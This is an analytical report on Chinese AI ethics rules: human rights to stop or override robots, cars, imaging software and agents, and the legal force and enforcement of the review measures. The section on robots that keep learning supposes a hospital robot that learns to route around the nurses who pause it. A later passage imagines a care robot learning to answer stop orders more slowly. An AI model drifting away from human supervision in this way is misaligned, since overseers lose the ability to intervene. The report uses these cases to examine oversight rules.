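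If an ethics committee ends a street trial of delivery robots, the research team complies by taking the robots off the street, whether or not the robots have a stop button. If an operator stops one robot before it hits a cyclist, the trial continues, and the robot may be back on the street within the hour. Once the research is over and the firm is selling the robots, the committee usually has no project left to suspend.

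The 2021 Norms contain the general right to stop a running machine, and guidelines for particular sectors set out parts of it in more detail.

| Document | What people can stop or overrule | Who can do it |
|---|---|---|
| 2023 Measures and 2026 AI Measures | A research project | The ethics committee |
| 2021 Norms | Any AI system | "Humans", without further detail |
| Driving guidelines, July 2025 | Automated control of a vehicle | The driver, or whoever else is responsible at that level of automation |
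| AI agent guidelines, May 2026 | An agent's decisions and improper behaviour | The user has the final say, and the developer can block and intervene |
| Medical imaging guidelines, August 2026 | An AI system's reading of a scan | The doctor |
| Robot guidelines, November 2026 | A robot's decisions and actions | "Humans", using means that the developer provides |

### Intelligent robots

The robot guidelines contain the most detailed rules on stopping a machine. MOST issued them for researchers and research institutions to consult, People's Daily reported. They cover robots that can perceive, decide, plan and control their own actions, and that work flexibly in unstructured or changing surroundings, according to IT之家's *我国发布伦理指引规范智能机器人研发，明确以人为本等 5 项基本原则*. This definition includes a robot that finds its own way around a hospital ward, but not a welding arm that repeats one movement behind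 a fence.

Wen reports that these robots must always be under effective human supervision and authorisation, and that people must always be able to suspend them (可中止控制). Developers must also provide a mechanism for manual intervention and transfer of control, so that people can pause, adjust or terminate a robot's operation when necessary.

Transferring control to a person can remove a danger that stopping the machine would leave in place. A kitchen robot that freezes while holding a pan of hot oil is still dangerous, so a cook is better off if they can steer its arm to the worktop than if they can only cut the power. "Adjust" covers milder measures, such as making the robot slow down or keep further away from people.

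The robot guidelines' verbs are also clearer than those in the 2021 Norms, which use only 中止 ("suspend"). The guidelines use 中止 for the general requirement, then name pausing (暂停) and terminating (终止) separately. Article 19 of the 2023 Measures uses the same two verbs for what a committee may do to a research project, as a summary on People's Daily Online shows. The guidelines therefore require that people be able to end a robot's operation as well as interrupt it. The operation here is probably the robot's current task, since the guidelines do not expressly give anyone a right to have a robot withdrawn from use.

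The Norms allow people to stop a system "at any time", but the robot guidelines are more cautious about timing, referring to pausing "when necessary" and to "necessary intervention". The most natural reading is that the controls must always work and that people decide when to use them. A developer could argue, however, that the robot may ignore a stop order it classifies as unnecessary. That would be hard to reconcile with the requirement of constant human control, though the guidelines do not specify who decides what is necessary.

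IT之家 reports that a robot's degree of autonomy should be an important basis for grading its risk and deciding how closely people must supervise it. One person might reasonably watch thirty warehouse robots that follow marked routes, but not thirty robots that choose their own way through a railway station. The developer has to work out how many robots one person can supervise.

Companies that develop a robot together, outsource part of the work or integrate another firm's technology must also settle who is responsible for what. This matters when a robot has to be stopped, because one company may build the body, another may supply the AI model and a third may run the remote control centre. A hospital that finds a fault needs to know which company can stop the robot.

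### Robots that keep learning

The guidelines set extra requirements for robots with highly autonomous features such as continuous learning and adaptive behaviour. Such a robot may pass a stop test in the factory but behave differently after a year of learning on the job. According to the Global Times, developers must pay particular attention to how learning affects human oversight and keep the robot's behaviour within limits that people can supervise and correct.

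Suppose a hospital robot delivers medicines and learns to shorten its delivery times. Nurses in one corridor often pause it because it gets in their way, so it learns to take a longer route through the basement, where nobody interrupts it. Nobody taught it to avoid supervision, and its stop button still works, but fewer people are close enough to press it.

The duty to examine this effect addresses loss of control more directly than Article 15(3) of the 2026 AI Measures, which covers only whether users can intervene. The duty applies even if the robot has no wish to escape. The guidelines do not prescribe a test, but a developer could repeat the same interventions after each round of learning and compare how quickly they work and how often they fail. An ethics committee could ask for those results at a follow-up review, and bad results would be a good reason to suspend the project.

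Developers of these robots must also set up a dedicated oversight mechanism that defines which decisions the robot makes, which its supervisors make, and when a human has to confirm an action. It might make sense for the hospital robot to ask for confirmation before it enters an operating theatre or hands over a controlled drug. The developer chooses these points, which is difficult because nurses who are asked for confirmation every two minutes will soon approve everything without looking.

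The guidelines also give a committee some help in interpreting the undefined phrase "high degree of autonomy" in the re-examination list. Continuous learning and adaptive behaviour are good signs that a system belongs on the list, but they would be a poor definition, because a lorry can drive all day unaided even if its software never changes after it leaves the factory.

A major technical update, a new function, greater autonomy or a new setting requires a new risk assessment and, where necessary, another ethics review. This rule works well for software updates released on a particular date, but a robot that learns a little every day changes gradually, so its developer would have to decide in advance how much change counts as major.

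### Driving automation

MOST's guidelines on driving automation research, released on 23 July 2025, divide responsibility by level of automation. Wang reports that they apply to developers, manufacturers and users. The levels run from 0 (emergency assistance) to 5 (full automation), according to Digital Policy Alert's *Ministry of Science and Technology released Guidelines on Ethics for Driving Automation*.

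Li (2025) reports in *New guidelines pave the way for ethical automated driving* that at Level 2 and below, where the car only assists, the driver remains responsible and must be able to take back control from the system immediately. At Levels 3 and 4, responsibility depends on the circumstances. At Level 5, the system drives and the user intervenes only in special situations. More generally, developers must design monitoring and emergency mechanisms that let whoever is responsible detect risks, intervene and control them in time.

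Under the driving guidelines, the automated system itself can be the responsible party at the higher levels of automation, according to ET Net, a Hong Kong news agency. That seems to conflict with the 2021 Norms, under which humans are ultimately responsible. The guidelines address this by requiring that the system's responsibility be traceable to a person or company, so in practice calling the system responsible mainly means that the driver is not responsible.

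These duties are hardest to meet when the car hands control to the driver. Suppose a Level 3 car is travelling at 100 kilometres an hour, or about 28 metres a second, while its driver reads messages on his phone. An accident blocks the lane 300 metres ahead, and the car signals him to take over. If he needs ten seconds to look up, understand the situation and take the wheel, the car will be about 20 metres from the accident by the time he can act.

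The driver can technically intervene throughout those ten seconds because the brake and steering wheel work, but he has almost no control over what happens. Although the manufacturer may be responsible for the car at that moment, no remote engineer could react in time either. If the driver doesn't respond, the only useful intervention is one the developers have already built into the car.

The ethics guidelines do not solve this problem, but a mandatory national standard published in August 2026 solves much of it. GB 44721-2026 covers Level 3 and Level 4 cars, buses and lorries and takes effect on 1 July 2027. Level 3 vehicles must monitor whether the driver is ready to take over, according to Qazinform's *China releases safety standards for autonomous vehicles*. According to MIIT's summary, the standard also regulates when a vehicle must begin a minimum-risk strategy and how it must carry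 it out. This typically means slowing down and stopping somewhere safe.

The car in the example would therefore have to monitor the driver's readiness before it needed him. It could warn him earlier, or begin to slow down if he didn't respond. This partly answers Yang and colleagues' objection that reliable automation makes drivers less alert, since the manufacturer can no longer assume the driver is paying attention. The standard also requires an automated system to drive at least as safely as a competent and attentive person. Independent laboratories test its performance on tracks, on roads and in simulations.

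A driver can also intervene too quickly. If he looks up in panic and jerks the wheel while the car is already steering around an accident, he may cause a worse one. An immediate override makes sense at Level 2, where the driver should have been watching the road, but at Level 3 he may not have been. The standard requires the car to leave automated mode safely, which could justify a gradual handover, but the driver would not have full control until the handover was complete.

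These problems already exist on public roads. Taiwan's United Daily News reported that the first Level 3 models had begun driving in designated areas by August 2026, almost a year before the standard takes effect. It also reported that He Xiaopeng, head of the carmaker Xpeng, had talked of skipping Level 3 for Level 4. A Level 4 car can bring itself to a safe stop, so it depends much less on the driver waking up in time.

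### Medical images and AI agents

In medical imaging, human control usually means rejecting a result, because the software does nothing to the patient that a person would need to stop. Xinhua's *China issues ethical guidelines for AI medical imaging* (2026) reports that the guidelines of August 2026 forbid using AI output as a final diagnosis and leave the final decision to doctors. The doctor can intervene after the software has read the scan and before treatment begins. She normally has minutes or hours to do so, much more time than the driver has.

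A doctor with the authority to overrule the software still needs a reason to disagree with it. According to Liu, the guidelines help by requiring developers to repeat their tests with different equipment, hospitals and groups of patients, and to make the way the software reads images explainable and open to checking. A doctor who knows that a model makes more mistakes with images from an older scanner will look at those images more carefully. If she sees only the word "normal" on the screen, she is more likely to accept the answer, even though her formal authority is the same.

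The doctor's final decision is also weak protection when the software chooses the order in which she sees the scans. If it puts a patient with a brain haemorrhage at the bottom of the list, the doctor still makes the diagnosis, but she may make it four hours too late.

Research participants may withdraw their authorisation at any time. This right to leave the study does not clearly extend to switching off a model already trained on their scans.

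Liu reports that the imaging guidelines also say reviewers should monitor a model after launch for performance drift, the loss of accuracy that can occur when patients or equipment change. A committee that learned of serious drift could suspend the research, but the hospital would still have to take the software out of service.

The May 2026 guidelines on AI agents reserve the final say for users, but this is harder to exercise than a doctor's review of scans. A doctor can review one scan at a time, while an agent organising a business trip may make several hundred small decisions in an hour. Users cannot approve them all and would have no reason to use the agent if they had to. Their final say is valuable mainly before steps that are hard to reverse, such as paying for a flight or messaging a client. For other steps, being able to undo the result may be enough.

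The agent guidelines also require that the developer be able to intervene. This matters because many agents run on a company's servers. A user who closes the app on his phone may believe he has stopped the agent while it continues to book hotels. Someone at the company may be the only person who can halt it, so the user's final say depends on the company passing on his order.

### A care robot and a confused patient

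The robot guidelines are harder to apply when the person giving the order does not fully understand the situation. For example, a woman with dementia might become frightened when a care robot has lifted her out of bed and is halfway to the wheelchair, and shout at it to stop. She would be left hanging in the air if the robot froze and would fall if it let go.

The power to adjust an operation offers a solution, since the robot can lower her gently back onto the bed, stop there and call a nurse. The guidelines also require a special risk assessment and protective design for robots that serve elderly or disabled people. People who need such a robot are often afraid or confused, so a developer who had not planned for this situation would have done the assessment badly.

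It is less clear whether her order should count. A nurse might say that the woman has to get up and does not know what she is asking for. As reported, the guidelines do not rank the patient, the nurse and the family, and they contain no test of whether someone is capable of giving a valid order. The duty to protect vulnerable people could support finishing the lift, or stopping it because she has no other way to resist.

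The best solution is probably to let anyone, including a confused patient, pause the robot in a safe position, but to let only a trained carer restart it. An unnecessary pause wastes a few minutes, whereas ignoring a real cry of pain could lead to a broken hip. This arrangement fits the requirement of human authorisation well, because the robot would need a responsible person's permission to resume.

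This solution fails if the pause itself does harm. A patient who orders the robot to stop every morning might never leave her bed, so at some point a carer must be able to overrule her. If the robot learns from experience and the nurse restarts it nearly every time, it may also learn that the patient's orders rarely matter and start to respond to them more slowly. The developer should check for this as part of the duty to examine how learning affects oversight.

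The guidelines are clearer about a companion robot that the woman no longer wants. Developers of robots for emotional interaction or long-term companionship must provide a way to leave the interaction and end the relationship. They must not train the robot to prolong its use or strengthen the user's attachment. A robot that begged her to let it stay would seem to conflict with these rules. But if she sent it away in the evening and asked for it the next morning, the guidelines would not require the developer to treat her first order as permanent.

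### What the guidelines add to the 2021 Norms

The sector guidelines' main addition to the 2021 Norms is a duty to build in a way to stop the machine. Developers of intelligent robots must now provide a mechanism for intervention, and an ethics committee can ask to see it. The guidelines on driving, imaging and agents specify who decides, whereas the Norms refer only to humans in general.

The guidelines are sometimes less strict than the Norms, however. MOST's guidelines on brain-computer interfaces, released in February 2024, require researchers to have stop procedures and emergency plans to protect participants, as Science and Technology Daily reported. They also warn against using the technology to replace or weaken human judgement in healthy people, but only until it has proved better than humans and society has accepted it. The Norms contain no such condition, and a developer could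 use the same argument for any machine that makes better decisions than people.

The ethics guidelines are all general about how well an intervention must work. As reported, the robot guidelines do not limit how long a robot may take to stop or how many robots one person may supervise, and they include no test of whether supervision is "effective". They also leave out bystanders, so a pedestrian has no assured way of moving a delivery robot that blocks the pavement, although its compulsory marking tells her that it is a robot.

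Coverage is also uneven across sectors. None of these guidelines is written for the control system of a power grid or a chemical plant, although a failure there could hurt far more people than a faulty companion robot. Developers of such systems have the Norms, the controllability criterion and any technical standards for their industry to guide them.

An ethics subcommittee can reasonably use general wording, because it is poorly placed to decide how many seconds a robot arm needs to stop. More exact rules can follow, as they did for driving, where a mandatory standard with required tests appeared about a year after the ethics guidelines. A similar standard for robots could set stopping times for different tasks and require developers to repeat the tests after a robot learns something new.

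## What legal force the commitments have

The commitments on human control and ethics review have less legal force than China's mandatory product standards. A carmaker that ignores the mandatory standard on driver takeovers cannot legally sell its cars, because the Standardization Law bars products that fall short of such standards. The 2021 Norms are not legally binding by themselves. The review measures impose duties on companies, but any punishment has to come from another law, and the laws they cite are poorly suited to ethics violations.

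### Where each document ranks

When MOST announced the 2021 Norms, it described them as ethical guidance (伦理指引) for people and organisations that work with AI. Article 3 requires everyone in AI to comply with the basic norms, but this wording does not raise the document's legal rank. An expert committee wrote the Norms, and no authority is responsible for enforcing them.

The way the 2023 Measures were issued shows that they are a normative document rather than a departmental rule. Chinese ministries publish departmental rules by numbered order, such as MOST's Order No. 20 on administrative penalties. The 2023 Measures were issued with an ordinary notice requiring government departments and other recipients to comply with them and carry them out. The 2026 AI Measures appear to have the same rank, since MIIT says the ten departments jointly "printed and distributed" them (联合印发), the usual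 verb for documents sent out by notice.

| Document | Rank | Effect on a private firm |
|---|---|---|
| Law on Science and Technology Progress | Law | Creates duties and penalties |
| 2022 Opinions | Joint policy of the Party leadership and central government, outside the formal ladder | Reaches the firm through the officials who must carry it out |
| 2023 Measures and 2026 AI Measures | Normative documents | Spell out a duty to review, with no penalty of their own |
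| Chongqing's guidance of 2024 | Local normative document | Explains the national duty and adds paperwork |
| 2021 Norms and MOST's ethics guidelines for robots, driving and imaging | Committee norms and guidance | Recommend conduct |

Officials have to follow a normative document, and a public university treats it as an instruction from above. A private firm has no such superior, but its duty to review research is based in statute. Article 98 of the National People's Congress' *Law of the People's Republic of China on Scientific and Technological Progress* (2021) commits the state to improving the governance of scientific ethics. Article 103 makes research institutes, universities and companies responsible for managing ethics and requires them to review their research under the relevant national rules. The two sets of measures supply those rules. A firm that refused to hold any review could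 hardly defend itself by arguing that the 2026 AI Measures are only a normative document.

### Why the measures cannot punish anyone by themselves

Article 16 of the National People's Congress' *Law of the People's Republic of China on Administrative Penalty* (2021) bars normative documents from creating penalties. Article 9 lists fines, confiscation, public criticism and even warnings as penalties, so the ban covers all of them. In its guidance on the law, Guangdong told officials to review the penalties they were imposing and stop using any that had no basis in a law, regulation or formal government rule.

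The drafters of the 2023 Measures worked within this limit. Article 47 lists the violations that a research institution or its staff can commit:

- getting approval by fraud, or forging or altering the approval documents
- starting a listed project without both the ethics review and the expert re-examination
- starting any other project that needs approval without having it
- going beyond what the committee approved
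- interfering with a review

Article 48 covers committee members who falsify material to help an applicant, abuse their power or neglect their duties. In CSET's translation, both articles leave the punishment to "the agency with jurisdiction", acting under laws, administrative regulations and other provisions. Article 32 of the 2026 AI Measures names four laws, on cybersecurity, data security, personal information, and science and technology progress, and allows for others, but it doesn't list violations.

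A ministry may lawfully describe a violation and leave the penalty to a higher law, but there is no penalty unless that law punishes the same conduct.

An authority can still order a firm to correct a violation without imposing a penalty. The Administrative Penalty Law separates correction orders from penalties and does not include them in the list in Article 9. Telling a firm to halt a project until the experts have examined it looks like correction, whereas ordering the firm to suspend its business is a penalty. For a start-up with one project, the two have the same effect. It could sue the authority, arguing that the order was a closure without a legal basis. The Administrative Litigation Law would also let it ask the court to review the normative document behind the order, which it could not do with a departmental rule.

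Ministries could strengthen the system by turning the measures into a departmental rule, but the gain would be small. Under Article 13 of the Administrative Penalty Law, a departmental rule can create minor penalties only where no law or administrative regulation covers the matter. A law already covers breaches of research ethics, so the rule would have to keep to the conduct and penalties set out in that law.

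One of the two MOST departmental rules that touch on the subject is Order No. 20, in force since April 2023. Gu, You and colleagues (2022), in a law firm's comment on the draft, classed it as procedural and found that it gave companies no new substantive duties. Article 2 of the final text lists the laws and regulations under which MOST may punish people, including the research statute and the rules on biosecurity and human genetic resources, but none specific to AI.

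The other, Order No. 24, covers the investigation and handling of violations in research. MOST revised it in February 2026, and the revision took effect on 20 March, the day the ten departments issued the AI Measures. It applies to companies, including private ones, as well as to universities and research institutes.

### What the four laws can impose

The laws named in Article 32 contain large fines, but mostly for other things.

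| Law | Closest provision on ethics | What brings a penalty | Heaviest sanction on an organisation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Law on Science and Technology Progress | Article 103 requires review, and Article 107 bans research that violates ethics | Research or applications that violate ethics (Article 112) | Confiscation of unlawful gains, an end to the project, and a temporary ban on publicly funded research and related permits; no fixed fine |
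| Cybersecurity Law, as amended from 1 January 2026 | Article 20 says that the state will improve ethical norms for AI | Failure to protect networks, among other breaches | A fine of 10 million yuan, where critical infrastructure loses its main functions |
| Data Security Law | Article 28 requires work with data to conform to social morality and ethics | Failure to protect data (Article 45) | A fine of 2 million yuan, or 10 million for core state data |
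| Personal Information Protection Law | Article 24 requires automated decisions to be transparent and fair | Unlawful handling of personal information (Article 66) | A fine of 50 million yuan or 5 per cent of the previous year's turnover |

The amended Cybersecurity Law now mentions AI ethics by name, but Article 20 gives the task of improving ethical norms to the state, alongside supporting research and building computing infrastructure, so a company cannot breach that provision. The law's fines could still apply if a power-grid controller let intruders in, whether or not an ethics committee had approved the controller.

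Article 28 of the Data Security Law, the one article on ethics, does apply to companies, and it covers research on new data technology as well as ordinary data processing. But the main fines in Article 45 apply only to breaches of Articles 27, 29 and 30, which contain the duties to secure data, respond to incidents and assess risks, so they do not cover breaches of Article 28.

The Personal Information Protection Law has by far the largest fines. In serious cases, it also allows the managers responsible to be fined up to 1 million yuan and temporarily banned from serving as directors or senior managers. The law would matter a great deal to a company that trained a surgical robot on patients' records without permission, but it would hardly apply to a system that learned to run a furnace from temperature readings.

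The remaining statute, on research, fits best and sets no fixed fine. The competent authority can order a correction. If a project received public money or brought unlawful gains, the authority can also end it and take that money back. In serious cases it can publicise the violation, impose penalties "according to law", and bar the offender for a time from publicly funded research and from applying for permits connected with such research. The phrase "according to law" means that the penalties are set out in another statute.

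It is also unclear whether Article 112 covers a missed procedure, since it punishes research that violates scientific ethics. A firm that skipped the expert panel could argue that its research was ethical and that it had only failed to get an opinion. The authority would answer that Article 103 makes review part of a company's ethical duties and that Article 47 of the 2023 Measures lists the omission as a violation. The authority's reading seems better, since review would be pointless if developers could skip it whenever they felt confident. But a normative document cannot widen an offence defined by law, so the firm would have a real argument in court.

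Limits on biotechnology research have a firmer legal basis than those on AI research, although the same 2023 list covers both fields. Under the Biosecurity Law, an organisation that carries out prohibited biotechnology research faces a fine of 1 to 10 million yuan, or more if it has earned over a million yuan from the work. Since 2021, the Criminal Law has allowed up to seven years in prison for implanting gene-edited embryos. Both provisions came after He Jiankui's experiment, and neither has a counterpart for AI research.

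### A private firm that skips the experts

Suppose a privately funded company in Chongqing plans to train a system to run a chlorine plant with no operator on duty. Its ethics committee approves the plan and notes that the project is on the re-examination list. Because the launch is late, the managers never apply for a panel to re-examine it. Engineers start training the system the day after the committee's approval, and an employee reports what happened.

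Article 46 of the 2023 Measures entitles her to report this to either the company or the authorities. Under Article 49, the company should investigate misconduct by its own staff, but a case against the company itself goes to the department above it. The company is the suspect here and, as a private firm, has no such department, so the case goes to the provincial-level science department, the Chongqing Science and Technology Bureau.

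A second authority may be involved, because the 2026 AI Measures have each provincial government designate a department for AI ethics, which need not be the science department. The designated department would have convened the panel that the company avoided, so it would know best what was missing. But the AI Measures do not specify which department investigates, and Article 35 refers matters they leave open to the 2023 Measures. The science bureau therefore has the stronger legal claim to handle the case.

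The violation itself is plain, because it is the second item in Article 47. What the company stands to lose depends mainly on facts that have little to do with the danger of the plant:

- If it has sold nothing and taken no public money, the bureau can order it to stop and apply to the experts. In a serious case the bureau can also publicise the violation and bar the company from publicly funded research.
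- If it has sold the system, the bureau can confiscate unlawful gains and end the project.
- If it trained the system on video of the plant's workers without a lawful basis, the Personal Information Protection Law applies, with its much larger fines.
- If chlorine escapes and injures people, the company owes them compensation, and its managers may face prosecution for causing a serious accident.

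In the second case, the dispute would be over how much money the bureau could confiscate. The Administrative Penalty Law defines illegal gains as those obtained from a violation of law. If the company had sold the system to three plants for 20 million yuan, the bureau could claim the whole sum, arguing that no sale would have been possible without the unlawful research. The company would reply that the buyers paid for working software, which it was free to sell, and that it earned nothing from the missing opinion. If the bureau accepted that argument, it would confiscate very little.

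In the first case, a ban on public research money matters little to a company that has never applied for any. The order to stop is likely to cost it more. The panel's opinion generally takes 30 days, and if the experts disapprove, the company has paid for months of engineering that it can't use. Even so, a manager who expected the experts to approve might decide that skipping their review was worth the risk, because the most likely result of discovery is an order to get that review.

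### The same project in a state-funded laboratory

A public university with a government grant for the same research would face a different investigator and a larger loss. Under Article 51 of the 2023 Measures, the body that manages the grant handles the case under its own project rules, and the university must cooperate and deal with the people responsible. Article 112 of the research statute allows the authority to end the project and recover the grant money without having to show that anyone profited.

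Researchers also risk their reputations. The National Natural Science Foundation's misconduct rules, revised in December 2022, list breaches of research ethics norms in funded projects as misconduct, alongside plagiarism and fabricated data. The rules apply from the funding application through to the use of the results.

A separate rule from 22 national bodies, including the Supreme People's Court and the Ministry of Public Security, classifies obtaining ethics approval by deception as research dishonesty. This would apply to a team that made up a successful shutdown test to get approval, but not to the team in this example, which failed to apply for approval but deceived nobody.

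These rules are severe for a professor whose next grant depends on a clean record, but a private firm can carry on with its investors' money. This is backwards if the aim is to control the riskiest systems, because companies build many of them and a chlorine plant is equally dangerous whoever paid for its software.

### How soft norms come to bind

The 2021 Norms can still affect what a developer must do, because documents with more force refer to them or to ethics norms in general. Article 3 of the 2023 Measures requires researchers to comply with "S&T [science and technology] ethics norms" as well as the law, and Article 46 lets anyone report conduct that violates such norms. Neither article names the 2021 Norms, but a state committee issued them as ethics norms for AI, and a reviewer looking for norms on the subject would find them first.

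Article 1 of Chongqing's guidance names the 2021 Norms among its bases, after the research statute and the two sets of national review measures for general science and medicine. The guidance also copies the Norms' definition of AI activities nearly word for word, which is why ethics review in Chongqing covers more than research.

An ethics committee can turn a recommendation in the Norms into a condition of approval. Suppose a company applies to develop a warehouse robot that nobody on the floor can stop. The committee relies on the Norms, which include the right to stop an AI system at any time, and refuses to approve the plan until the robot has a stop button. The company's design breaks no law, but going ahead without approval is a violation under Article 25 of the guidance, which repeats the national list.

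The guidance's covering notice tells districts and institutions to comply, but Article 27 describes the text as general guidance only and gives precedence to any law, regulation or rule that differs from it. The chapter on violations is headed "reminders of the risk of violations" (违规风险提示). The heading is probably accurate, since neither a city science bureau nor a ministry can create penalties through a normative document.

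Funding is a second way to give the commitments force. A funding body can set any lawful conditions on the projects it pays for, and it can turn down an application without having a power to punish. Hunan has written separate working rules on ethics for projects in its provincial science plan, and researchers accept those rules when they take a grant under the plan. A compilation of ethics policies on a college website lists the rules alongside the 2023 Measures.

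The third source of legal force, and the most powerful for a consumer company, is the filing of AI services. The rules that Xie and colleagues describe require filing or registration for any generative AI service that can shape public opinion. Officials reportedly look at ethics review during filing, so a missing review can delay a launch. The delay may cost a company far more than an order to correct its conduct under Article 112, and the authority does not have to prove an offence.

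But the filing rules don't cover every company. The generative AI measures exempt companies that develop a model or use it internally but offer nothing to the public in China. The firm with the chlorine plant sells to industry, takes no grants and doesn't have to file its system as a public service. The system could therefore fall outside all three routes, even though it is exactly the kind that the re-examination list was meant to cover.

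### Could a user sue to stop a system?

A user could not win a case on Article 3(4) of the Norms alone, because Chinese courts decide civil cases on laws, judicial interpretations and certain regulations. A 2009 Supreme People's Court provision allows judges to draw on other normative documents in their reasoning if they find them lawful and valid. A judge deciding whether a company had been negligent, for example, might therefore accept the Norms as a sign of what a careful developer would do. But the Norms come from an expert committee, and it is doubtful that such a text counts even for this purpose.

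Reporting the developer is easier but gives the user less control. Article 46 allows anyone to complain to the authorities, and Article 31 of the 2026 AI Measures requires both the authorities and developers to set up channels for reports. The authority then decides what to do, and the user cannot require it to switch the system off.

Other laws protect some of what the Norms set out. The Personal Information Protection Law comes closest to protecting the right to decide for oneself. If a decision made only by automated means has a major effect on someone's interests, Article 24 lets that person demand an explanation and refuse to have the matter decided that way. Article 50 lets people sue if a company refuses a request to exercise their rights. A rejected loan applicant could use these articles, as could a courier whose account an algorithm had closed. The courier would be in a much stronger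 position than under the Norms, because he would get a decision by a human being, but the dispatch system would keep running.

The right to refuse a service has a counterpart in the algorithm rules of 2022. Xie and colleagues note that companies must let users switch off personalised recommendations. This rule ranks high enough in law to support penalties, but it only lets users turn off one function, and only for themselves.

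The closest thing to a right to end an AI system permanently is in an April 2026 draft on digital humans, the computer-generated figures that present programmes or sell goods online. According to Xie and colleagues' summary, a company would have to delete a digital human if the person whose likeness or data it had used withdrew consent, but viewers could not require its deletion.

A bystander has to rely on general tort law. Article 1167 of the Civil Code allows people whose safety or property is in danger to ask a court to make the responsible party stop and remove the danger, and Article 1205 applies the same remedy to defective products. If a delivery robot keeps driving at pedestrians outside a woman's home, she can sue without having bought anything. Under these articles she must show a danger, and finding the robot unpleasant is not enough, whereas the Norms let people stop a system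 without giving a reason.

A lawsuit cannot secure a right to stop a machine *at any time*, because even an urgent court order takes hours or days. A court can require a manufacturer to install a stop button or pay damages for not having one, but someone who is on site or has remote access, and is allowed to act, still has to stop the machine. If the terms of service promise users a right to stop it, a user can sue the company for breaking that promise. That claim would be more reliable than any based on the Norms, but the company writes the terms and can leave the promise out.

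### Soft law and cautious companies

On paper, these are soft rules. A lawyer who looked only at penalties would tell the chlorine company that its legal risk was modest, which would be true as long as nobody got hurt. The lawyer would hardly mention the 2021 Norms or the sector guidelines.

Chinese business lawyers advise their clients to follow the 2026 AI Measures. Xie and colleagues list the Measures among seven instruments that make up China's basic framework for regulating AI, alongside departmental rules that can carry fines, and recommend that companies build the requirements into every stage of a product's life. They pay little attention to legal rank, since their seventh instrument is the draft on digital humans, which had no legal force at the time. MIIT also assumes that companies will comply. It presents the exemption from expert re-examination as relief from a burden, and the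 rule would not burden companies that felt free to ignore it.

This caution is well founded because a company deals with the same ministries repeatedly, over filings, subsidies, standards and public contracts, and an official who thinks badly of it can lawfully delay its business in many ways. Trial measures can also become stricter, and a firm that already has a committee and records will spend much less on adapting than one starting from nothing.

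The law firms' advice is limited evidence, because they earn money from compliance work and tend to recommend more of it. It shows what careful clients are told, which may differ from what a small developer in a hurry does. Companies can also treat a document as binding more easily when its requirements are definite. A company can appoint seven committee members and register them within 30 days, but it is harder to know what "always under human control" requires, and a company can sincerely accept that phrase without changing its product.

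The practical force of the rules therefore depends on how much a company needs from the state. A large consumer platform that must file its services and wants public contracts has strong reasons to treat the 2026 AI Measures as law. A privately funded maker of industrial control systems has far fewer reasons to do so. The legislature could change that by adding a fine to Article 112 for starting a listed project without expert re-examination.

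## How the rules have been applied

By December 2026, China had built much of its system for reviewing AI research, including a national register, provincial pools of experts, application forms and a six-month pilot programme. It is hard to find out whether any of this has changed the design of a machine or stopped a project, because committees report to officials and the rules do not require them to publish their decisions.

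### The national register

MOST's registration platform was ready before the 2023 Measures took effect. The platform's user manual (2023), which the Institute of Scientific and Technical Information of China wrote that November, covers registering ethics committees and projects that are on the re-examination list. On 19 January 2024, Shanghai's science and technology commission (2024) announced in *关于开展科技伦理管理信息登记的通知* that the platform was open. Universities, research institutes, hospitals and companies in the city had to use it if they set up a committee or carried out a listed project.

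A search found no figure for the number of committees on the platform or the share that handle AI. A total would be hard to interpret because the platform covers all sciences, and hospitals had committees long before AI companies did. A committee of five doctors, an ethicist and a lawyer counts as one entry even if it has never reviewed an AI project.

A better measure would be how many committee members know about AI. Chongqing's guidance includes a form on which each committee states how many of its members come from medicine, life science, AI, ethics, law and other fields, so the city could work out which committees have an AI specialist.

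Projects enter the register of listed projects only after approval, so even a complete public copy would not show those that a committee or an expert panel turned down.

### Refusals and changes leave little trace

In their annual return to Chongqing's science bureau, institutions give ten figures on projects, including how many went through the general, simplified and emergency procedures, how many had a follow-up review and how many went to the experts. They also report the committee's budget and the number of meetings, training sessions and consultations.

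The return has no space for the number of projects that the committee rejected, sent back or suspended, so a committee that approved all 40 of its projects could submit the same return as one that rejected 20. The closest figure to a result is the number of appeals, since an appeal suggests that someone disagreed with a decision. The log that each committee keeps has no column for outcomes either.

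The committee has information on how often it has intervened. The form for recording a meeting's decision includes a vote tally and an option to suspend or terminate approved research. An official who wanted this information would have to ask for the forms.

Chongqing's voting slip is also a poor match for the 2026 AI Measures. Members can choose approval, approval after necessary changes, or disapproval, but the slip has no option for the second review that the AI Measures now call for after changes. Unless the city has revised its 2024 forms, a member who wants to see a better emergency stop before approving a robot has to write that in the space for other comments.

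The application form for ethics review is the same for every field of science. It covers the purpose of the research, its scientific basis, procedure, risks and value, so the research team decides whether to mention how anyone would stop an AI system.

Even perfect records of refusals would not show all the effects of review. Suppose a company adds a manual brake to its warehouse robot because it expects the committee to ask for one, and the committee approves the plan at the first meeting. The file would look the same as one from a committee that approves everything. To tell the two apart, someone would have to compare the company's earlier drafts with the plan it submitted.

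The specialist literature contains equally little evidence of punishment. Zhou, Sun and Zhou called in 2024 for tougher investigation and penalties, but their article describes no AI case in which anyone was punished.

### A university's AI form

Zhou, Sun and Zhou found that university ethics committees were concentrated in medical universities and in the medical schools of general universities, which they thought was far from enough. But the Suzhou institute of the University of Science and Technology of China has a separate route for AI in its procedure for ethics review at the project application stage, *项目申请阶段伦理审查受理范围与操作步骤*. A project that uses both AI and patients' samples has to go through two routes.

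| Route | Who must apply | What the form asks about risk |
|---|---|---|
| Medicine | Teams that study people, their samples or their records | Possible harm to participants, and how the team will deal with it |
| Laboratory animals | Teams that use laboratory animals | The number of animals and the reasons for it, the staff's qualifications and the animals' living conditions |
| AI | Teams whose AI work may create ethical risks to health, human dignity, the environment, public order or sustainable development | Whether the project is in a high-risk category, and what the team will do about risks such as privacy leaks, misuse and bias |

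The AI form has 12 questions. The first reproduces the three categories on the 2026 re-examination list, including highly autonomous decision systems, and the researcher ticks any that apply. Four questions are about data, and others cover the type of algorithm, the expected users and the field of application.

None of the form's questions covers how a person could stop or override the system. A researcher training a program to run a furnace could tick the box for high autonomy and complete the form without mentioning an off switch. The natural place to mention one is the last question, on risks and safeguards, but the answer is limited to 300 Chinese characters, roughly 200 English words. The examples given there would lead most applicants to write about privacy and bias, even for a furnace that uses no personal data.

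In one respect the form is stricter than the 2026 AI Measures, because it names misuse as a risk to consider.

The procedure is for researchers applying for grants, and the certificate they receive is valid only for that application. If they win the grant, they must apply again for a formal review, and the head of the project signs a promise to do so. This is a sensible answer to the rubber-stamping of grant proposals, because the quick check is no longer treated as a full review. But it works only if the second review takes place, and a team that already has its grant has less reason to apply for that review promptly.

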